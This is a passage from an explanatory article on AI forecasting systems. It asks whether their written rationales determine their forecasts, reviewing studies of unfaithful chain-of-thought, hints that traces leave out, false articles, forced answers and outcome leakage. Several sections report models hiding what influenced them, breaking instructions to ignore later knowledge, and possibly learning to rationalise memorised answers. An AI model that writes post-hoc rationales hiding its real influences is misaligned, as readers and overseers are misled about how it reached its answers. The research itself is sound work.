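The factor of 1.5 is an illustration, and designers normally fit the factor to past outcomes. A factor above 1 helps if the combined forecasts have been too cautious. Halawi and colleagues' system, for example, rarely gave low probabilities, and they suspect that safety training had taught the model to hedge. But standard corrections didn't improve their results, and Murphy found no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of his methods limits the factor to at most 1, so it can only pull forecasts towards 50% or leave them unchanged. A factor of 0.8 would combine the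 three runs into a forecast of 0.66.

The same three rationales could therefore accompany 0.66, 0.69 or 0.77. None of them contains an argument for 0.77 or any mention of the factor, which comes from the outcomes of other questions.

The three probabilities and the formula explain the last stage exactly. They show how much each run contributed. Without the run that gave 0.80, the final forecast would be 0.69 instead of 0.77. This explanation is as faithful as the breakdown of an additive model, but its inputs are the runs, and how the model produced each run's probability remains hidden.

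Another approach is to have a language model read all the rationales and write its own final forecast, so that the final number comes with at least one rationale. In preliminary tests, Murphy gave a model the reasoning from every run, without the probabilities, and let it search further to settle disagreements. The resulting forecasts were less accurate than a simple average of the runs' probabilities. A system that uses the average can still include a summary of the runs, but that summary is a post-hoc explanation because it is written after the average is calculated.

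### Share prices and other numerical series

Language models also forecast numbers, and Halawi and colleagues cite several attempts from 2023 to forecast time series with them. Half of the questions in Murphy's main test come from time series, turned into yes-or-no questions such as "Will a company's share price be higher on a given date than it is today?" The agent can download past prices, search the news and write a rationale as usual.

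The agent did much worse on these questions, with a Brier Index of 62.7 against 83.8 on market questions. It still beat a baseline that used only how often the answer had been "yes" for each type of question, which scored 58.3. Keeping a written belief raised the score by only 0.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and not at all for Gemini 3 Flash.

A story about a share price is especially easy to mistake for an explanation of the forecast. The agent might write three paragraphs about a product launch and give a 54% chance that the price will rise, when similar shares have risen in 54% of past periods. A reader can't tell from those paragraphs how much the launch changed the probability, if at all. N-BEATS, by contrast, would return a trend and a seasonal part that add up to its forecast.

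### How accurate these systems are

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Murphy's questions came from ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing forecasting test. When Cassi AI's system was tested for equal accuracy with the superforecasters, the p-value was 0.41, so a gap like the observed one would often arise by chance if the two were equally accurate. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and warns that they may shift as more questions resolve.

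Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all come from one round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. The comparison therefore relies on a statistical adjustment between different sets of questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

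A more important weakness for readers of the rationales is that a system can score well on market questions by staying close to the market price and still write at length about politics. ForecastBench gives entrants the price on these questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that, as of 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters tested had beaten the price it was given, after correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, Murphy's agent clearly beat the simple baseline on numerical series, but its lead over the market price was small enough to be due to chance.

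Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so its tournaments are a better test of independent judgement. From January to April 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and the bots an hour and a half. The score for a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes" is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

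The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' lead could be chance. The bots had averaged −20 in the second quarter of 2025. If the professionals gave 70% to something that happened, a bot would score −20 for giving it 57% and −1.25 for giving it 69%.

Individual bots are not as good as the team. When Metaculus ranked everyone separately, nine of the ten professionals placed above every bot. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and a bot came third, according to Astral Codex Ten. The blog considers the best humans and the best bots too close to say which are better.

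On yes-or-no questions, the bot team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. With ten bots, that is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth highest. If those two forecasts are 60% and 66%, the team's forecast is 63%, and no bot has written a rationale for that number.

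## Whether the written reasoning determines the forecast

A language model that gives a 70% chance of a rate cut by 31 March might end its reasoning trace by writing that inflation is falling, so the bank has a 45% chance of cutting at each of its two remaining meetings, and the chance of at least one cut is 1 − 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.70. The forecast follows from this calculation, but the model could still have settled on 70% before it wrote anything and then chosen 45% to match.

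Two experiments can help tell these cases apart. A tester can change the prompt, for example by replacing the news of falling inflation with news of rising inflation. If the trace contains the reasoning behind the forecast, a change that moves the forecast should also show up in the trace. Or the tester can leave the prompt alone, change the 45% in the trace to 20%, and let the model continue from there. A model that uses its trace should arrive at 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. If it still returns 70%, the calculation did not determine the forecast.

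### From the prompt through the trace to the answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe faithful reasoning as information that flows from the prompt through the trace to the answer, with no shortcut around the trace. They set three conditions:

- Sufficiency: the trace leaves little doubt about the answer. In symbols, H(answer | trace) is low, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.
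- Completeness: for someone who has the trace, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, or I(prompt; answer | trace) ≈ 0, where I is the information that the prompt still adds.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

The calculation about the two meetings is sufficient, because anyone can work out the 70% from it, but it may not be necessary, since the model could have taken the 70% from a market price in the prompt. A vaguer trace, with only an argument that a cut is likely, would be incomplete if the market price determined whether the model returned 65% or 80%.

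A reader can judge from the text whether the written reasoning is sufficient for the answer, but testing whether it was necessary requires an intervention. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning traces off after each sentence and had the model answer from the remaining text. If the answer stops changing early on, the model had probably reached its conclusion before writing the later sentences. They warn that such reasoning can still be faithful, since a model may correctly write down reasons it has already used. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) also inserted errors into the reasoning. Models changed their answers much more often when they had worked through a series of smaller questions than when they had written an ordinary trace.

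Measures of faithfulness can be wrong. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to a panel of language models, 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged the hint's influence, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. One of the researchers' measures of necessity, which records how far a model's answer shifts when its access to the trace is blocked, ranked the two models in the wrong order. Measures based on how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in the prompt and the trace ranked them correctly.

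### Hints that the trace leaves out

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts an early test from 2023, in which Turpin and co-authors changed the prompt by adding text that suggested a particular answer. The suggestion shifted the models' answers considerably, but their written reasoning did not mention it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a much larger test of this kind on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, once without a hint and then with several hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer in the hint. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the trace openly relied on the hint.

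It did so in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. Among the hints, the rate was lowest for the one about an earlier conversation, at 35.5%.

These rates depend heavily on how the traces are judged. Young's second procedure, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor said", gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge gave 53.9%. Many of the professor-hint traces probably mentioned the professor but presented the answer as the result of independent reasoning.

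A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A forecasting service that shows users only the final answer may therefore leave out an influence that the trace mentions.

A trace that never mentions a hint isn't necessarily unfaithful, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues. A hint might lead a model to reconsider an option and find a good argument for it. The trace could then report that argument accurately, though a reader still wouldn't know what prompted the model to reconsider.

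Training can make a model more likely to use information without mentioning it. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. They rewarded only correct answers. The model increasingly followed the guess, even when it was wrong, but seldom mentioned it. They then changed the training so that only the text of the written reasoning could directly affect the parameter updates, and the model mentioned the guess far more often. When they made the same change with a larger model, it followed wrong hints about as often as before but usually mentioned them.

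A market price resembles the professor's guess because it is usually a good guide and a model can follow it without writing out any reasoning. Forecasters trained only on outcomes could therefore learn to do the same. A tester could check for this by changing the price in the prompt from 65% to 40%, leaving the articles unchanged, and comparing both the forecasts and the traces.

### Removing one article

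*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tests a model built for forecasting. The researchers work at Eternis, which makes the model, and at Goodfire, which develops tools for studying the inside of neural networks and so has an interest in finding that written reasoning is not enough. Goodfire's AI agent ran the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed and edited the results.

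Eternis-Forecaster comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Eternis trained the smaller one from Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. Like OpenForecaster, both usually receive a few news passages with each question and return a trace, a short answer and the probability that the answer is right.

In the first experiment, the researchers removed one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 pairs of prompts with and without an article. They ran the 8-billion-parameter model three times on each prompt and averaged its stated probabilities. They measured the change in the forecast as the difference between the two averages.

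To measure the change in the trace, they combined two scores for how similar two texts are, one based on shared words and one on matching sequences of characters. Even with an identical prompt, the model writes a somewhat different trace each time, so they corrected for this:

change in trace = similarity among traces from the original prompt − similarity between those traces and the ones written without the article

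Suppose traces from the original prompt have an average similarity of 0.40 to one another. If their similarity to the new traces is 0.35, the change is 0.05. If it is 0.41, the change is −0.01, which counts as no change because the new traces differ from the originals no more than another run of the original prompt would.

Changes in the forecast and changes in the trace had a rank correlation of only 0.215, where 1 would mean that larger changes in one always came with larger changes in the other. The forecast moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 pairs, and in 107 of these (23%) the trace showed no change.

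This is evidence that an article can influence a forecast without visibly affecting the written reasoning, but the 23% shouldn't be taken literally, because text similarity is a crude measure of whether reasoning has changed. If a trace of forty sentences lost the one sentence that had supported a high probability, its similarity score would barely change. Conversely, the researchers renumbered the remaining articles, so a trace could count as changed because it referred to "Article 2" instead of "Article 3", even though its argument was the same.

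Chance also affects the score. If removing an article had no effect on the trace, the measured change should still be above zero about half the time. The 107 cases with no measured change could therefore be about half of roughly 200 cases in which the reasoning stayed the same.

Chance can also move the forecast. If the stated probability varied between runs of the same prompt with a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points, and the variation were roughly normal, about 35% of pairs would differ by more than 5 points even if the articles had no effect, the same share the researchers found (460 of 1,303). They list sampling variation as something to rule out, but report no result for that check in the main text. In some of the 107 cases, the article may have changed neither the forecast nor the trace. Random variation would also weaken the correlation, so the true relation between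 the two changes may be stronger than 0.215.

The stated probability is also only the model's confidence in whichever answer it gives. If removing an article made the model switch from one politician to another, with 60% confidence in each, the measured change would be zero, so the experiment could miss the cases where an article mattered most.

Running each prompt more times would reduce the noise, and a reader could compare the arguments instead of the wording. The researchers also report that a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, tracked changes in the forecast better than the text did.

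### Adding a false article

In a second experiment, Sarfati and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write one misleading article for each of 489 questions and added it to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged whether the 8-billion-parameter model's traces cited the article and what they made of it. The results, as percentages of the questions, were:

| | Trace mentions the false article | Trace does not mention it |
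|---|---|---|
| Forecast follows the article | 81.2 | 2.5 |
| Forecast does not follow it | 14.7 | 1.6 |

The model followed the false article on more than 80% of questions and nearly always mentioned the article in its trace, so a reader of the trace would at least know which article to check. The model itself did little checking, and Sarfati and colleagues write that it treats any plausible article as strong evidence.

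The model was correct 86% to 94% of the time when the articles in the prompt contained the right answer, and only 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. It evidently looks for a suitable answer in the articles, including false ones.

In 2.9% of the questions where the forecast followed the false article, the influence was silent, meaning that none of the question's traces mentioned the article. In the first experiment, the influence was silent in 23% of the article removals that moved the forecast. The two rates are not comparable, because the 2.9% is a share of questions and the 23% a share of pairs, and because a judge looked for a mention in this experiment while a formula compared wording in the first. The 2.9% is also lenient, because a question counted as mentioning the article if any of its three traces did. Counting each trace separately gives 3.8%.

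There may also be a real difference. A false article that points to a new answer stands out, and a model that adopts that answer has an obvious source to cite. Genuine articles often overlap, and one of them may make the model only slightly more confident in an answer it would have given anyway. This weaker influence is probably more common in ordinary forecasts, and the first experiment measured it badly.

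A mention of an article in the trace also doesn't show how much the article affected the forecast. Suppose the false article raised the probability from 20% to 75%. A trace that listed it as one of five considerations would count as transparent, but a reader couldn't tell that the other four supported only 20%.

### When the news changes and the number does not

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, studied how real news affects forecasts. They collected 1,613 pairs, each with a yes-or-no question from Metaculus and a related news item. Six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters forecast each question with and without the news. The researchers then compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the combined forecast of Metaculus users.

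The researchers sorted each change into up, down or still. The best model agreed with the users on 35% of the pairs, barely above the 33% expected from random choice. The researchers conclude that models often get the direction right but move too little, though 35% agreement seems too low to support the claim about direction.

The measurement causes part of the problem. The models had to state their confidence as a whole number from 1 to 10, while any change in the users' forecast, however small, counted as a move up or down. If the users went from 60% to 62%, a model that answered 6 both times would count as wrong. The users may also have been reacting to something other than the chosen news item.

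Three of the models agreed with the users more often when the researchers asked them directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B agreed on 49% of the pairs when asked directly, compared with 34% when the researchers calculated the direction from its stated confidence. A model can therefore explain reasonably well what a news item means for a question without changing its own forecast to match. A sentence such as "this makes a cut more likely" in a trace is weak evidence that the item raised the model's probability.

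The general-purpose models that Yuan and colleagues tested hardly reacted to real news, while Eternis-Forecaster followed almost any false article. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Eternis had trained its model to forecast from articles, and the false articles were written to mislead it. Yuan and colleagues paired each question with a headline and a short excerpt.

### Answering without the reasoning

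Sarfati and colleagues also tested what happens without any trace. They gave the 32-billion-parameter model an empty reasoning section followed by the start of an answer, so that it had to answer at once. They compared these forced answers with the ones it gave after reasoning, using ten runs of each kind per question. Besides the 302 test questions, they used two sets based on later news from Al Jazeera:

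| | Test questions | Al Jazeera, late 2025 | Al Jazeera, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer matches the most common reasoned answer | 67% | 64% | 56% |
| Rank correlation between stated confidence with and without reasoning | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the test questions and by less on the other questions. When the forced answer was wrong, the model reached the right answer after reasoning 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, it presumably gave a different wrong answer.

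The researchers used this to save computation. They trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the probabilities the model gave to different forced answers, when it could skip the reasoning. This cut generated text by 30% to 47%, while accuracy stayed within about one point of that with full reasoning.

Some of the mismatches between forced and reasoned answers are probably ordinary variation between runs, because two reasoned runs can also disagree. With the 8-billion-parameter model, on average only 66% of the runs on a question gave its most common answer, even at the lowest randomness setting. The reasoning may therefore have changed even less than the 67% would indicate.

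The result for confidence matters more to someone who reads a rationale to find out why the model returned 70% and not 40%. The model gave nearly the same probability whether or not it wrote out reasoning about base rates, obstacles and rival candidates.

The traces could still be true. The model may reach the same answer one way when it has to respond at once and another way when it writes out its reasons. Similarly, a person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can also get there by adding eights, and the addition is then a true account of how she got the answer that time. The traces had some effect. On about two-thirds of the test questions, the model gave its leading answer a higher probability after its own reasoning than after an empty reasoning section. This probability is the model's internal chance of writing that answer, not the confidence it states.

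A direct test would be to edit the reasoning, for example the 45% for each meeting, and check whether the stated probability changes to match. Sarfati and colleagues describe experiments that change the articles or remove the whole trace, but none that change an argument within it. The experiments also used different versions of the model, so the 23% and the 67% aren't measurements of the same forecaster.

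### Tasks that need written steps

A trace can be informative even if it is not fully faithful. Baker and co-authors made this argument, as Young recounts, and it is most convincing for tasks that a model can't do without writing. A model can follow a professor's hint without writing anything about it. But if it can't hold all the intermediate results of a long calculation in its activations, it has to write some of them down, and anyone who reads the trace can see them.

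Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, tested this idea in a very simple setting. They trained small language models on lines such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

where the numbers wrap around at 97, so that −1 becomes 96. They then replaced the 18 in the written step. If the new number is 50, a model that uses the step should answer 50 − 19 = 31. A model that skips it and works from the original problem will still answer 96.

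Models trained on clean data used the written step. When the researchers put random errors into the steps in the training data, the models kept using the steps up to a certain error rate and learned to skip them above it. They skipped steps less often on harder problems, which had three operations instead of two. The researchers think this is because training favours the simpler rule, and calculating from the written step is simpler than doing the whole problem at once.

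This supports the argument that difficulty makes a trace more faithful, but it also shows how training can undo the effect. If the written steps in the training data are a poor guide to the final answer, a model learns to answer without using them. Halawi and colleagues' training texts had a mild form of this defect, since an argument for 70% could end in a forecast of 65%. Their results don't show whether this led GPT-4 to answer without using the written steps.

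Eternis-Forecaster does not seem to need written steps to forecast from a few articles. Forcing it to answer at once lowered its score by only 1.9 points, and the drop would have been far larger if it needed them. Most questions ask for a name or a place, and the model can often pick one directly from the articles. It can also state a confidence that suits the difficulty of the question.

Other forecasts may depend more on the written reasoning. The chance of at least one cut in six meetings, for example, is hard to calculate in one step when each meeting has a different probability. Larger models may also make better use of their reasoning. Metaculus's bots did better with more reasoning effort, and although the extra computation alone may explain those gains, they are a reason not to assume the forced-answer result applies to every forecaster.

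Agents also depend on their written text because they have to write a search query before they can read the results, and changing the query changes the evidence. The version of Murphy's agent that discards old search results depends on its written belief too, for easy and hard questions alike. But an agent could still get from the evidence to a final probability without using its written arguments, as Eternis-Forecaster seems to do.

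A good forecasting record can't show whether the written reasoning determined the forecasts. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured how much models relied on information beyond what their written steps presented as support. On mathematics problems and questions that combine several facts, models whose answers relied more on such information were more uncertain, but not consistently more or less accurate. If the same holds for forecasting, finding out whether a trace determined the forecast requires an experiment like changing 45% to 20%.

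## Remembered outcomes that the written reasoning leaves out

Someone testing a forecaster on past events can delete an article from the prompt, but not what the model learned in training. Suppose a tester asks a model to imagine that it is January 2023 and forecast whether a central bank will cut rates by 31 March. If the model's training data run to 2025, they probably include reports of the decision. The model may answer 90% and cite falling inflation, which a reader would take for an ordinary forecast.

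Testers use past questions because new ones can take months or years to resolve. If a question resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end, the model can't have learned the outcome in training. Newer models have later cutoffs, which leaves fewer such questions, so some testers use older questions and tell the model to ignore everything after a chosen date.

### Telling a model to forget

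Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether such an instruction works. They gave nine models yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Of these questions, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the nine cutoffs (April 2024), so every model had probably seen the answers. Up to 276 had resolved after the latest cutoff (January 2025), so no model had. The researchers ran each model three times per question, averaged its probabilities, and computed

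gap = average Brier score on later questions − average Brier score on earlier questions

If the instruction stopped models from using remembered outcomes, the gap should be close to zero. It closed only 48% of the gap, ranging from 91% for business questions to 33% for politics. Li and colleagues suspect that heavy news coverage makes the outcomes of elections and similar events harder to suppress.

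They also had the models write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o then checked the traces on the earlier questions for logical errors and for references to anything after the permitted date. Human checkers agreed with it on 94% of a sample of 36 traces. The results with the instruction in place were:

| | Reasoning-trained models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when answering directly | 0.086 | 0.064 |
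| Gap with written reasoning | 0.097 | 0.067 |
| Traces without forbidden references | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Logically consistent traces | 99.4% | 96.7% |

Almost every trace passed, but the gap was no smaller than when the models answered directly, so someone who read only the traces would have wrongly concluded that the instruction worked.

Some leaks of remembered outcomes are obvious from the written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified its membership. In other cases, the reasoning isn't enough to tell whether there was a leak. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 1 January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that such ceasefires are rare, suggested 10–20% as a rough starting point, and answered 4%. A remembered outcome may have lowered the answer,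 but a sensible forecaster who didn't know the outcome could also have gone that low.

### How a partial memory improves a forecast

A model doesn't have to remember a result clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a contaminated forecast as a mixture:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is the strength of the memory, from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened. Suppose that without the memory the model would forecast a 40% chance of a rate cut, that the bank did cut, and that w is 0.5. The model returns 70%, and its Brier score falls by three-quarters, from 0.36 to 0.09. A written argument for 70% would not look suspicious.

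To test whether leaked outcomes improve scores, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on news-style documents about forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, and the other's were the same but omitted them. On questions with 64 such documents each, the copy trained on the outcomes had an average Brier score 0.063 lower. On questions with no documents, the two copies scored about the same. The benefit was largest on the questions where the other copy scored worst.

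### Whether the later questions were harder

To check whether the gap arose because the later questions were harder, Li and colleagues looked at the forecasts that Metaculus users made in the first two weeks of each question. The users averaged 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a gap of 0.011. The models averaged about 0.11 and 0.24, so they looked far better than the users on the earlier questions and no better on the later ones. The models' gap of 0.13 is larger than those in the table, so the 0.11 probably comes from runs without the instruction. But even the smallest gap in the table is about six times the users' gap.

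However, the users forecast each question soon after it opened, whereas the instruction gave the models the same date for every question. A model that used no information from after 1 January 2023 would be forecasting at most about 15 months ahead on the earlier questions and more than two years ahead on the later ones. Some gap might therefore remain even if a model followed the instruction perfectly.

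Comparing the models on the same questions avoids this problem. Li and colleagues did this with questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fall between their two main sets. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024, before these questions resolved, and it scored 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek-V3.2's data ran to about the end of the year, and it scored 0.136. On questions that resolved after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so it doesn't seem to be the better forecaster.

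This is good evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, but the two models differ in more than their cutoffs. They come from different companies, and only GPT-5.1 is in the reasoning-trained group. DeepSeek could have been better on the topics of late 2024 and worse on those of 2025. Li and colleagues don't give the number of questions in this comparison or a margin of error. They also list DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, so it may not have seen the last few results.

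DeepSeek could also have had more background information without having seen the outcomes. A model trained on news up to December has information about which negotiations are under way and which candidates are ahead. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd, so background information can make a difference nearly as large as some of the gaps in the table.

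A model that uses background from 2024 after a tester has told it to stop at 2023 violates the instruction, whether or not it has also memorized the result. But the distinction between background and results affects how much of the gap counts as remembered outcomes.

The timing of the decline is also some evidence of remembered outcomes. Accuracy should fall gradually if background knowledge is becoming outdated, but suddenly at the training cutoff if the model had been remembering outcomes. GPT-5.1's Brier score (higher is worse) rose by about 0.13 around September 2024, and DeepSeek's rose by about 0.17 around January 2025. Question difficulty can't easily explain why the models got worse at different times. However, the scores are quarterly averages, which can make a steep decline look sudden.

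Zhang and Stadie looked for such jumps in newer models and found one, of 0.078, at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025. They compared each of five other models with a control model whose performance changed similarly with question dates, and found no significant leakage. The smallest effect that each comparison could reliably detect ranged from 0.046 to 0.098, so some comparisons could have missed a difference like the 0.068 between DeepSeek and GPT-5.1.

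### Whether training taught the models to rationalise

Li and colleagues suggest why the reasoning-trained models had both cleaner traces and larger gaps. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers and traces that follow instructions, and these two goals conflict when a model remembers an outcome it was told to ignore. The model might then learn to write an acceptable argument that leads to the remembered answer.

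Their experiment didn't test this. It compared three reasoning-trained models with six others that differ in size, maker and cutoff. All three had cutoffs in September 2024 or later, while four of the other six had cutoffs in August or earlier, so the reasoning-trained models may simply have been trained on more text about the events of 2023. The grouping is also questionable, because Li and colleagues placed OpenAI's two gpt-oss models with the others, although OpenAI describes them as reasoning models. A proper test would measure the gap in one model before and after reinforcement learning.

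Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, ran a test closer to this one in mathematics and medicine. They taught small models the answers to exam questions, mostly without reasoning, and then trained them on the same questions with reinforcement learning. One model's accuracy on a medical exam rose from 49.5% to 61.2%. But among correct answers to the medical training questions, the reasoning was worse than before the reinforcement learning.

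This makes the suggestion more believable, because it shows that rewarding a model for answers it has already memorized can worsen its reasoning. It doesn't establish that this happened to the forecasters. Their traces were more consistent than those of the other models, and nobody has shown that their reinforcement learning included the Metaculus questions.

### The same economy with a different date

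In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) compare the same model's answers to the same question under a real date and a fake one. They gave the model three US statistics for a past date (the central bank's interest rate, economic growth and inflation) and asked for an explanation followed by a forecast for one year ahead. In a second prompt, they kept the three figures but changed the date to 15 February 2030. In both prompts, they told the model to ignore everything after a point three years before the real date, apart from the figures supplied. A model that follows this instruction should give much the same forecasts either way.

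The test covered three models and 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version of each prompt. All three models failed the test, whether they were forecasting interest rates, growth or inflation. The differences were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020.

The figures for November 2008 were growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. With the real date, the models mostly inferred a recession and gave lower forecasts than when the same figures were dated 2030. DeepSeek-V3.1 often argued, with the real date, that weak growth was a bigger danger than inflation because interest rates were so low. Eliseev and Seleznev call this a very logical conclusion and say it is often hard to suspect from such explanations that a model is using later knowledge. But with the 2030 date, the model treated rising inflation as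 the bigger danger, so its argument about low rates can't fully explain its 2008 forecast.

This doesn't prove that the model remembered what happened after November 2008. The forbidden period began in November 2005, and by late 2008 the crisis was already front-page news. The model may also be reacting to the year 2030 itself. The researchers tried other future dates up to 2035 and usually, but not always, found much smaller differences. They also ran a version that allowed knowledge up to the forecast date. In one answer dated August 2008, Qwen3 openly cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

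Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested a model's memory of outcomes more directly. They told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US growth in a given quarter was above 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before this artificial cutoff, 98.0% for quarters between it and the model's real cutoff, and 40% for quarters after the real cutoff, though there were only about five of those. They also note that a poor score wouldn't show that the instruction had worked, because the model could be imitating a forecaster who doesn't know the answer.

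### Judging a forecaster by its past rationales

Someone choosing a forecasting system might read a hundred of its old rationales to check whether the arguments were sensible and the forecasts right. If the results could have been in the model's training data, this check is very weak evidence of how well the system will forecast new events. Remembered results can improve the choice of arguments as well as the forecast. A model trained on reports that a central bank cut rates can cite the weak growth that turned out to matter and leave out the strong wage figures that didn't, but it will have no such reports to draw on for next year's decision.

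*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) splits each rationale into separate claims, looks up when each claim became public, and uses Shapley values to estimate how much it moved the forecast. When a date instruction was the only safeguard, claims that were too recent accounted for 5.2% of the total influence for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. This method is useful for finding leaks that a rationale states. But if a memory moves the forecast from 40% to 70% and the model doesn't write it down, even a careful audit of the text has no claim to look up.

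Checking when a question resolved is a better safeguard against remembered outcomes than reading the model's reasoning. A reader can require that every question resolved after the model's training cutoff, as Halawi and colleagues did. This isn't enough if the system searches the web, because old pages may contain later updates. On questions that resolved after all the cutoffs, Zhang and colleagues still traced 16.7% to 18.5% of the influence on the forecasts to claims too recent for the forecasts to use, even though the search tool filtered results by date. Murphy added a filter that reads the search results, and a second language model judged that 1.5% of the results that got through still contained leaks. He also scanned the reasoning traces for later events. That scan would miss an outcome the model remembered but didn't mention, though his models' advertised cutoffs came before the forecast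 dates.

A reader can test directly whether a model remembers the outcome of a question that was settled before its training cutoff. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price went up, went down or was unknown. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a large government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If the model also predicts "up" when shown the loan announcement and cites the loan as its reason, that explanation is not evidence that it is skilled at reading news. Across many companies and dates, the model's forecasts from headlines predicted share prices better where its recall was stronger, but this link disappeared for dates after the training cutoff.

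Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn that when a model outputs "unknown", a different prompt may still bring out memorized information. A buyer can avoid the problem by having the system forecast events that haven't happened yet, saving each rationale with its date, and waiting for the results.

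## Reading a forecast from the model's internal activity

If a remembered outcome or a news article changes a model's forecast, it does so by changing the model's activations, whether or not the model writes about it. Someone who can record the activations might therefore find influences that the reasoning trace leaves out. Activations are hard to interpret, because a language model computes thousands of them for every token and none are labeled.

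### How a probe works

A probe looks for one piece of information in the activations. To build one that estimates whether a forecast is right, researchers:

1. run the forecaster on many questions whose outcomes they know
2. record the activations at one layer for every token of the prompt and the reasoning trace
3. pool the activations, for example by averaging them over all the tokens
4. train a linear classifier to predict from the pooled activations whether each answer proved right

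The forecaster itself doesn't change. If x₁ to x_N are the lists of activations for the N tokens, a mean-pooled probe computes

- average: x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N
- score: z = w · x̄ + b
- estimated chance that the answer is right: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The expression w · x̄ is the sum of the average's entries, each multiplied by its own weight. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. If each token had only two activations, and they averaged 2 and 1, then weights of 0.6 and −0.5 and a constant of 0.1 would give a score of (0.6 × 2) − (0.5 × 1) + 0.1 = 0.8, and the probe would return 69%.

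Anyone can check the probe's sum, as with the shop's additive model, but the probe's inputs aren't things like weekdays and holidays, so it is semantically opaque in the sense used by De Felice and colleagues.

Sarfati and colleagues built probes for the 8-billion-parameter version of Eternis-Forecaster. They tried all 36 layers, seven stopping points in the text and three ways of pooling: a plain average, an average with learned weights and a covariance method that records how patterns of activation vary together. They settled on a covariance probe at layer 21, read near the end of the trace.

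### Is the probe better than the stated confidence?

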